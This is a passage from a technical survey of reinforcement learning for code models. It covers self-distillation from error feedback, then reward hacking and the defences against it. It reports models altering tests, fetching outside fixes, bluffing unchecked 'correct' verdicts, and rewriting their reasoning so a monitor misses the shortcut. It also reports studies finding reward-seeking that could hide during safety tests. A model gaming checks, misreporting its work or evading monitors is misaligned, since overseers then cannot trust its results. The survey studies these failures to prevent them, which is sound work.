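Before training, the models gained almost nothing from error messages and often repeated their previous program. To test whether the trained models were using the text or just trying again, Gehring and colleagues replaced the messages with ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired their programs much less reliably, but their chance of at least one success in ten conversations fell only slightly, so some of the benefit comes from trying different programs.

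The smaller model became worse at independent attempts, which is a problem if the feedback won't be there in use. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found something similar in February 2026. Ordinary multi-turn training improved the second attempt and did little for the first. (They also call their approach RLTF, but it is unrelated to the 2023 method.)

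In their remedy, the model makes an attempt, a judge criticises it, and the model revises. Training then raises the probability of producing a good revision from the original prompt alone. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts. If two of eight first attempts pass and all eight revisions pass, every revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the baseline were the revisions' own average, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that worked every time.

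Training on text written under a different prompt theoretically requires a correction that multiplies together the probability ratios of all the tokens. This correction was so noisy that leaving it out gave better results, despite the bias. A second method trains the model to predict the critique. Both methods beat single-turn GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

### A teacher made from the same model

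On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek now uses to merge its specialist models, trains a student model to match a stronger teacher's probabilities at every token of text the student generates. The developer needs a stronger model and has to run it throughout training. Comparing the probabilities may also be difficult if the two models split text into different tokens.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, removed the stronger model. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt. The student first writes a group of attempts, and the environment runs them. The software then builds a second prompt, which contains the question, a passing attempt from the same group if there is one, and otherwise the error message. The self-teacher doesn't write a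 new answer. It reads the student's original attempt under the second prompt, and the software records how the probabilities change. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)\big)$$

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y_{<t} is the attempt up to position t. The "stopgrad" operation treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Without it, training could also shrink the loss by making the model ignore the feedback.

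The gradient of this loss has the same form as a policy gradient, with a separate advantage for every possible token v at every position:

$$A_t^{\text{SDPO}}(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad A_t^{\text{GRPO}} = r - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

The GRPO advantage here omits the division by the standard deviation, as in the version that Hübotter and colleagues used for comparison.

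Suppose eight attempts at `mean_positive` all fail, and the teacher's prompt for the one above contains the division-by-zero message, the line number and the input `[-2, -5]`. With invented but plausible probabilities, three of the tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Probability without the message | Probability with it | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `kept`, the name chosen in line 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
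| `return`, at the start of line 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 | 0 |
| `if`, which could have come there instead | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 | none |

SDPO doesn't change the probability of the harmless name, makes `return` less likely at that point, and makes `if` more likely even though the student never wrote it. GRPO provides no learning signal because all eight rewards are equal. If two other attempts had passed, GRPO would have given every token in this one, including the name, an advantage of −0.25.

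The probability changes are similarly concentrated in real attempts. When Qwen3-8B wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and received feedback not to include n, the probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range. The extra computation is one pass over existing text, which is much faster than generating more.

| Method | Text used for training | Signal | Stronger teacher needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
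| SFT | Written by a person or another model | Every token | Yes, or a human author |
| GRPO | The model's own attempts | One number per attempt | No |
| RLEF | The model's own attempts and revisions | One number per response | No |
| Text-feedback training on revisions | The model's own revisions | One number per revision | No, but a judge writes the critiques |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own attempts | Every token | Yes |
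| SDPO | The model's own attempts | Every token | No |

### Results on LiveCodeBench

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on the 131 contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6 from February to May 2025. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many generations.

Training and scoring used the same 131 problems, and the tests that supplied feedback were a random half of the tests used for scoring, so these percentages don't measure performance on new problems. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods had the same advantage, but it would be unfair to compare these results with those of models that never trained on these problems.

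The experiment included an SFT baseline, which trained the model on the correct answers the self-teacher wrote after reading the feedback. This reached 42.7%, slightly above GRPO, but needed twice as many generations as SDPO. Average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell most with SFT, from 43.5% to 41.4%, compared with 41.8% for GRPO and 42.4% for SDPO.

How much of the gain came from the error text? Another experiment, scored after at most 60 training steps, varied the contents of the teacher's prompt:

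| Feedback available to the teacher | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| Passing attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error text alone did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, although GRPO had 80 steps to reach that figure. It helped when combined with the model's own successes. Including the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt made results worse, because the teacher then tended to favor the same approach.

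SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into one number per attempt, which removed the token-level detail. So the feedback helped both by improving the score of the whole attempt and by showing which tokens to change.

Weaker models gain less from error messages, because they have to use the message to work out where their program went wrong. SDPO was only slightly ahead of GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, and behind it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

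The teacher also works better when it changes slowly. When it used the student's latest weights at every step, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%. Moving the teacher's weights 1% of the way towards the student's at each update raised this to 49.3%, and blending the initial and current teachers' predictions gave 50.6%. In experiments on science questions and tool use, the team also made training more stable by replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats student and teacher symmetrically.

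Because SDPO can learn from failures alone, Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time, starting with no solution. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation with feedback. Only SDPO solved one of the problems, first after 321 attempts. The threefold speed-up that the paper highlights is for reaching a 22% chance of success. But averaged over the nine problems, SDPO needed about four-fifths as many attempts as repeated sampling, and it was slower on four of them.

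### Replications and failures

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (October 2026) repeats the LiveCodeBench comparison with four random seeds. On problems and tests seen in training, SDPO scored 48.6% and GRPO 43.8% with Qwen3-8B, 49.2% and 45.4% with Qwen3-14B, and 52.9% and 39.7% with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. SDPO therefore does beat GRPO on this benchmark, though its lead with Qwen3-8B is smaller than in the original comparison. But the same Qwen3-8B set-up scored only 30.1% on the unseen test split. Although harder problems may explain some of that drop, it is a reason to doubt that the model learned much that carries over.

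Self-distillation has clearly failed in some mathematics experiments. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with SDPO, putting a full correct solution in the teacher's prompt. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Their explanation is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt has no need to hesitate. Adding the solution to the prompt for problems the model found hard cut its answers from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 183 per answer to nine. The student learns to write with the same confidence but has no solution to consult, so it backtracks less when it goes wrong.

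An SFT experiment supports this account. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, and its AIME 2024 accuracy dropped from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers written without seeing the solution, accuracy was 51.0%. SDPO's answers to science and tool-use questions were about a third as long as GRPO's and usually more accurate, so brevity isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues argue that confident shortcuts work when the training tasks resemble the test, but fail on a wide range of unfamiliar problems.

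*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied a related method in which a frozen teacher reads a reference solution. After 50 steps of self-distillation on APPS, Qwen3-8B averaged 71.9% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 71.3% before training and 70.5% after GRPO. Self-distillation took 1.8 GPU-hours and GRPO took 62. The two smaller models lost about a point each with self-distillation, whereas GRPO kept or slightly improved their scores. Self-distillation could also sharply reduce accuracy when applied after SFT. One 4-billion-parameter model fell from 34.7% to 2.0% on competition maths, whereas GRPO left it at 33.7%.

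Li and colleagues also varied the teacher's prompt. With attempts capped at 1,024 tokens, giving the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem lowered average accuracy by 1.0 points, as much as giving it the right solution did. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 42.2% after training with wrong answers in the teacher's prompt and 39.9% with correct ones. Part of the teacher's signal evidently comes from having a different prompt, regardless of its content. These experiments used reference solutions rather than error messages, so they don't overturn the SDPO results. A matching control for SDPO would use messages from unrelated programs, as the RLEF control did.

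*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving the student towards a teacher with a higher expected reward doesn't guarantee improvement, and that the form of KL divergence in SDPO's loss can lower the student's reward even when the teacher is better.

Suppose, for example, that a student gives one correct answer a probability of 50%, another correct answer 1%, and a wrong answer 49%. The teacher gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, so it is right 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the student. The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the student's own probability, so the 1% answer barely rises at first. The 50% answer falls, and most of the probability it loses goes to the wrong answer. The student's success rate therefore drops at the start of training, even though it would rise to 60% if the student matched the teacher completely.

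### When the message misleads or gives away the answer

An error message describes the first thing that went wrong, which may not be the most important. In one attempt that Hübotter and colleagues print, Python reported that the program had tried to add a number to text. The model had also noted that its method would be too slow for large inputs, and fixing only the reported error would leave it too slow. Messages can also be wrong. The same team discarded one hard problem because the tests rejected correct programs over rounding. A scalar reward would be wrong there too, but an error message would also push the model to change specific correct tokens.

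One response is to have the model interpret the error message before learning from it. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), the model first diagnoses each failure and adds reusable lessons to a lasting "playbook". The teacher then uses these along with the raw feedback. The diagnosis can be mistaken, since the same model writes it.

Test results can also reveal too much. A typical wrong-answer message lists the input, the program's output and the expected output, so a model can pass that test on its next turn by returning the expected value. Gehring and colleagues kept their private tests out of the messages for this reason. In SDPO, a program with hard-coded answers that passed all the public tests would also become the example of a correct solution for the rest of its group. Developers who train on error text therefore need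 some tests whose expected outputs never appear in it, and should use those tests to judge which attempts are correct.

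## Preventing reward for work not done

Keeping expected outputs hidden removes one way to get unearned reward, but a coding model can still edit the tests, find the official fix online or claim a success that nobody checks. A genuine but incorrect solution may also pass weak tests. However, a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the checker can pass almost every time, so training can turn a rare shortcut into the model's usual behaviour.

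### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose ordinary attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time, and 2% of the model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes. The average reward is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.069, so the expected advantage is +0.93 for the shortcut and −0.02 for an ordinary attempt. Each update makes the shortcut more likely, so it appears and earns reward in more groups, and its use grows slowly at first and then rapidly. On an easier task, where ordinary attempts pass 80% of the time, the shortcut's advantage is only +0.20.

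Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) observed both patterns in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. In a 160-step run with no defence, hacking stayed rare for the first 50 steps, then rose to 66% of attempts in the last ten. Early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The reward alone doesn't show whether the model is learning the task or a shortcut, because it rises in both cases. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute the true score of every attempt. The model had to list the features that led an access rule to allow or block a request. A flawed checker tested only whether the listed features were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its lists, in one case citing eight features when three determined the outcome.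 The flawed checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact checker raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

Before training, they had measured how often each flawed checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Combined with a short pilot run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure, such as padding or a reward that quickly reached its maximum and no longer gave the model a useful training signal. The measurements and pilot run did not reliably predict how severe the failure would be.

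### Shortcuts in software tasks

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used an automated reviewer to look for shortcuts in an internal model's attempts to fix bugs from real GitHub projects. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories, since those could contain the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
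|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

Pass rates were above average only when the model used one of the two kinds of outside lookup. The team takes the lower rates for the other behaviours as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of those shortcuts. That is plausible, but a model may also turn to shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, which would lower the pass rate even if they helped. Some of these behaviours, such as reading a project's history, can also be ordinary engineering, so the percentages measure suspicious behaviour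 rather than proven cheating.

The categories overlap with shortcuts in formal verification. A model that weakens its own Dafny specification, for example, is in effect altering the grader.

### When an unchecked claim pays

A model can also earn reward by claiming a result that the checker can't test. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) showed models a Python function and asked whether it was correct. To earn reward for answering "buggy", a model had to supply an input on which the function failed, and a program checked it. The answer "correct" needed no evidence and always earned reward. They chose this reward so that each buggy function would stand in for one whose bug the tests miss, and answering "correct" on it would be a bluff.

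Let b be the payment for the unchecked claim, r the payment for a working counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample works. A bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces whichever pays more, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One 3-billion-parameter coding model started with p = 0.735. If the rewards for honest success and for bluffing are both 1, its honest attempts average 0.735, so bluffing gets a higher reward. With the bluffing reward kept at 1, r would have to be above 1.36 for honest attempts to average more.

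They tested the rule in seven set-ups, which covered code, logic puzzles, and maths problems where the model could get a guaranteed reward by answering "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honest answers in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, and in six of the set-ups they found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

Runs slightly below the threshold of 1 could either stay honest or collapse, because p rises as the model gets better at finding valid evidence. The model stays honest if p rises fast enough, before honest attempts disappear. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, at the rate the starting model would have received, so improvement brought no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest, while all nine with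 random rewards collapsed.

Updates on correct programs complicate the rule. While the model learns to call those programs correct, the same tendency spreads to the buggy ones. Writing κ for the relative strength of this pull, an update favours honesty only when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers. The pull weakens as the answers on correct programs settle. On code, runs with a ratio of 1.25 therefore fell nearly to zero honesty before starting to recover.

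A much larger reward for honesty causes the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model's evidence has improved. This worked on the logic puzzles, but they didn't test it on code.

The collapsed models still encoded the right answer internally, although training had changed the answers they gave. On the logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before training separated true cases from false ones after the collapse, scoring 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

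If both answers can come with proof, a developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only answers that include it. On the logic puzzles, such a reward kept models at least 90% honest throughout. For code, proving that a function is correct would require a program verifier and a specification.

### Isolated grading and hidden tests

Isolated grading keeps the model's code away from the files and processes that determine its score. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) use a thorough form of isolation for a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. The grader works on a copy of the model's files in a separate container. It rebuilds the program from source, then runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. The model can often use some public checks while it works, but most tasks also have hidden checks for grading.

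Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own graders and found several submissions that scored well without doing the work. One reused stored results to make an encryption function appear 194 times faster, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. The grader now varies the inputs on every timed call. The main drawback of this approach is the skilled labour it requires. Engineers with at least five years of experience reviewed each task in two rounds, and someone has to keep looking for new attacks.

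Isolation also can't make up for having too few tests. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 32 isolated tasks with only two or three tests each, and 22.3% of its attempts still passed by a shortcut. On one task, the public examples had inputs 3 and 7, both with the answer 1. The model wrote a formula that returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, but the correct answer for 15 is different. Adding tests generated during training reduced the share of attempts that passed by a shortcut to 2.1%.

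### Watching how the model works

A final patch may look the same whether the model worked out the fix or copied it from a website. The Qwen Team therefore added a behaviour monitor to check the log of commands, network requests and edited files against a list of suspicious patterns. Attempts that match receive a penalty. Periodically during training, another agent reads recent attempts, prioritising those that passed or set off the monitor, and the team adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

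The table averages the results over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor in training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Set off the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests and set off the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without setting it off | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model scores almost eight points lower on tests alone. Its rate of clean passes is 20 points higher, but the monitor used in training also decided which passes were clean. Any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate success, so 0.6% is a lower limit on the true rate of successful hacking.

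Monitoring also takes computing time and requires regular maintenance. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed checker stays reliable as the model improves, so developers have to keep updating both the checker and the monitor.

### Why penalties can reward disguise

A penalty can teach a model to avoid detection when it depends on how the model describes its work. Let r be the ordinary test reward, and let M be 1 if a monitor flags the attempt and 0 otherwise. The penalised reward is

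$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r(\text{code})\,\big(1 - M(\text{reasoning}, \text{code})\big)$$

Suppose four of eight attempts use the same shortcut and the other four are honest failures that score 0. In two of the shortcut attempts, the model openly describes the shortcut, so the monitor flags them and they also score 0. In the other two, it describes the same code as routine optimisation, so the monitor misses them and they score 1. The average is 0.25, so the two disguised attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Training therefore makes both the shortcut and the misleading description more likely.

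Lu and colleagues saw this happen when a 32-billion-parameter monitor read both the reasoning and the code. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of shortcuts. Among passing attempts, the share whose code matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. In one example, the model read test data that it should not have used and called this "cache preheating". Overall, the monitored run had slightly more hacking than the run with no defence.

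When the monitor was given only the code, with comments removed, the model could no longer avoid detection by changing its explanation. Hacking almost disappeared, but without the model's reasoning the monitor wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions as hacks. It penalised about 86 valid solutions for every real hack it caught.

### Repairing the environment during training

Lu and colleagues compared penalties with several other defences in 20 training runs. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking. The main runs lasted 160 GRPO steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The 256 training tasks had eight kinds of weakness, such as editable tests or exposed answers.

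Their own method, online environment repair, leaves the reward for a shortcut unchanged when it first appears and then fixes the flaw that allowed it:

1. The current tests score every attempt in the usual way, and GRPO updates the model.

2. Detectors examine the attempts that passed. They look for changes to protected files, reads of forbidden data, interference with the tests, and programs that behave differently in a clean environment. They ignore the model's reasoning, so a candid explanation doesn't bring an earlier repair.

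3. When a detector finds something, a 32-billion-parameter model proposes a repair.

4. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task's requirements and existing tests intact, makes the shortcut fail, and still accepts a reference solution and earlier attempts that raised no alarm.

5. In the full version, the system also copies structural repairs to similar tasks.

The last condition in step 4 protects the model from false alarms. If the detector flags a valid solution, the repair would have to reject that solution while accepting others that behave the same way. All 448 false alarms in two of the runs led to rejected repairs, and no valid solution lost its reward.

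The table shows hacking during training, followed by results on 120 held-out tasks whose weaknesses remained in place. Pass@8 here counts only genuine solutions.

| Defence | Hacking, average over training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Held-out pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the starting model | 30.5% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
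| Penalty from a monitor that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads only code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from the execution detectors | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Dropping flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training only | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| The same, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
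| Repair during training | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| The same, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Repair with copying cut average hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The model's pass@8 was 24.2% before training. It rose to 46.7% after training with repair and fell to 21.7% after training without any defence.

Dropping flagged tasks failed because false alarms accumulate. If each of 16 valid attempts has a 5% chance of being flagged, the task has a 56% chance of removal in a single visit. By step 55, only five of the 256 tasks were left. Ignoring flagged attempts kept all the tasks, but 18.2% of groups gave no training signal. The execution detectors made few mistakes about real shortcuts, but a penalty based on them also punished correct programs that were too slow for the clean environment.

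Repairing tasks before training fixed only nine of them, because the starting model hadn't yet found most of the weaknesses. Copying those repairs to similar tasks protected 192 tasks, enough to keep hacking rare for the whole run. The full online method protected all 256 with 11 new repairs and 341 copies, using about half a GPU-hour. Delaying repairs by 20 steps barely changed the results, but delaying them by 50 reduced pass@8 to 39.2%.

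The method worked much worse when Lu and colleagues started it late, applying it for 80 steps to a model that had already learned to hack under the reasoning penalty. Hacking fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps on the training tasks, whose flaws had been repaired, but 85.7% of attempts were still hacks on held-out tasks that kept their flaws.

The evidence against dropping tasks or penalising visible reasoning is strong because the differences are huge. The advantage of repair over the better alternatives is less certain. With repair, the model solved 56 of the 120 held-out tasks, compared with 48 when training ignored flagged attempts and 46 with the execution-based penalty. Tests across the 120 tasks favour repair, but the 20 runs were spread over almost as many set-ups, so it is unclear how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. On another 64 tasks with unfamiliar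 loopholes, all three methods eliminated hacking. All these results come from one small model on single-turn Python tasks.

### Using demonstrations to catch what tests miss

A test suite can accept a patch that no programmer would want, such as one that rewrites a whole function to fix one line. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to cover some of what the tests leave out. They train a discriminator, a second model that estimates whether an output came from the demonstrations or from the model in training. The reward is

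$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes the checker}] \times D$$

where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. Multiplying the two means that a failed attempt earns nothing, however much it resembles the examples.

The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so a shortcut loses value as it spreads. An ideal discriminator gives an output the score

$$D^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

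where ρ is how often that output appears in the demonstrations and π is how often the policy produces it. If a shortcut appears in 10% of both, D is 0.5. If it grows to 90% of the policy's outputs, D falls to 0.10, while honest solutions, now 10% of outputs but 90% of demonstrations, score 0.90.

Damani and colleagues tested hacking on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both its solution and the test file, so it can pass by changing the tests. This hack appeared in 10% of the demonstrations. The combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with a hacking rate of 1%. The hacking rate was more than 96% with ordinary reinforcement learning after SFT, even with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Hacking also rose under the combined reward at about step 30, but soon fell back.

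The test favoured the discriminator, which could see the altered test file directly. A rule that restored the original file before grading would have stopped the same hack without demonstrations. The method is more useful for qualities that are hard to state as a rule. In an experiment on fixing bugs in competition programs, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and kept the edits close in size to human ones. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tended to rewrite the code from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

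SFT alone and training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits, but neither improved accuracy much. The model learned what a fix should look like from the demonstrations and whether it worked from the tests. Combining the two requires a good set of demonstrations and a second model, the discriminator, which can make training unstable. The discriminator is also a learned reward model with its own errors, so it brings back some of the risk that a program-based reward was meant to avoid.

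### Effects outside the original task

Reward hacking may also affect behaviour outside the flawed tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Part of that evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025). Telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, can reduce the effect but does not always prevent it.

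Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research studied a related trait called reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's wishes act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

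The tested models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each figure is the share of attempts, out of about 300, in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

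The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing left this version about as honest as before, while believing the opposite made it far more honest. In 14 coding evaluations with choices such as which kind of quotation mark to use, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, although the strength of the trend varied. Sensitivity to what other authorities wanted changed little.

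The effect was similar in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after other training that taught it to reward hack.

The pattern may not hold for every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it is evidence against assuming that all RLVR makes models reward-seeking.

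### Why such traits might spread

Training can make a trait more common even if the checker never looks for it. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how this happens. Let z be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if not, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. If the trait of each output is fixed, the change in the trait's overall frequency is

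$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(z, w)$$

Suppose a model has eight equally likely outputs, and four of them pass. Three of the passing outputs and one of the failing ones include reasoning about the grader. If an update multiplies the probability of each passing output by 1.1 and of each failing one by 0.9, the probability of an output that includes such reasoning rises from 50% to 52.5%, although the reward never depended on that reasoning.

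*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on a very simple policy trained with GRPO. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and traits that appeared in no output could not change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of only punishing the resulting behaviour.

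The long-term risks are still predictions. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because satisfying the grader works on almost any task. They also warn that a reward-seeking model could score well on safety tests and then behave badly when it believes no grader is present. Training on a wider range of tasks is the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal, but it may not help here, because a model that correctly predicts the grader still earns full reward. *Physics of RL* suggests that greater variety even makes reward-seeking more likely, though it bases this on a mathematical toy model, not an experiment on a language model.

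## Testing whether reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning

A model trained with reinforcement learning may be no better than one trained on reference outputs, even if it earns its reward without exploiting flaws in the reward. When reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its gain has to be measured from the SFT model, because a comparison with the base model combines the effects of both stages. In the full version of Sagtani and Garg's study of failed training runs, SFT followed by GRPO raised a model's score on altered tasks by about 52 points out of 100, but GRPO contributed only about a third of a point.

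### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should be applied to the same starting model, use the same training tasks and be evaluated on the same test, in a format that was used in both kinds of training. The DafnyBench comparison did not meet the last condition, because SFT trained the model to finish in one turn and the test allowed 20.

The amount of data is harder to equalise. Suppose GRPO makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and 2,000 of the 8,000 attempts pass. SFT could train on 1,000 answers (one correct answer per task), 2,000 (matching GRPO's correct attempts) or 8,000 (matching all its attempts). With 8,000 answers of similar length, updating the weights takes about the same compute for both methods. But GRPO also has to generate its attempts, while SFT needs a person or another model to write its answers. No single choice equalises everything, so it helps to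 report results for more than one.

Different comparisons also answer different questions:

| Compare SFT followed by reinforcement learning with | Question |
|---|---|
| The SFT model | Did the second stage add anything? |
| More SFT at the same cost | Was reinforcement learning the better use of the computing? |
| SFT on attempts that the checker accepted | Did the algorithm matter, or only the filtered text? |
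| The same second stage with random rewards | Did the verdicts matter? |

### Random rewards as a control

Reinforcement learning can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the checker's verdicts, for example by making the model use one of its existing habits more consistently. To test for this, a developer can repeat the run with random rewards at the same overall pass rate. These rewards don't depend on the output, so the average update is zero before clipping. Individual updates still move the weights, and clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so a model may drift in a consistent direction even when the rewards are noise. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards can improve reasoning performance, and Hou and colleagues describe this as happening under suitable conditions.

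In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, verdicts that carried no information produced less than a tenth of the improvement that correct ones did, so nearly all of the gain depended on the tests. A study that reports only the run with correct verdicts can't show how much of its gain depended on the tests.

### The claim that SFT memorises

The best-known claim is in the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on one version each of a street navigation task and a card game, in which the model combines four card values to make 24, then tested them on altered versions. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that SFT on correct expert demonstrations worsened performance when the inputs changed but the rules stayed the same, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint improved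 it.

If reinforcement learning is itself the better method, it should still beat supervised fine-tuning when both are trained on the same amount of data. Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons didn't ensure that the amounts were equal.

### Giving SFT as many samples

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths and tested it on five maths benchmarks and 12 general reasoning benchmarks covering science, planning and other subjects. GRPO, with eight attempts per prompt, raised the maths average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8.

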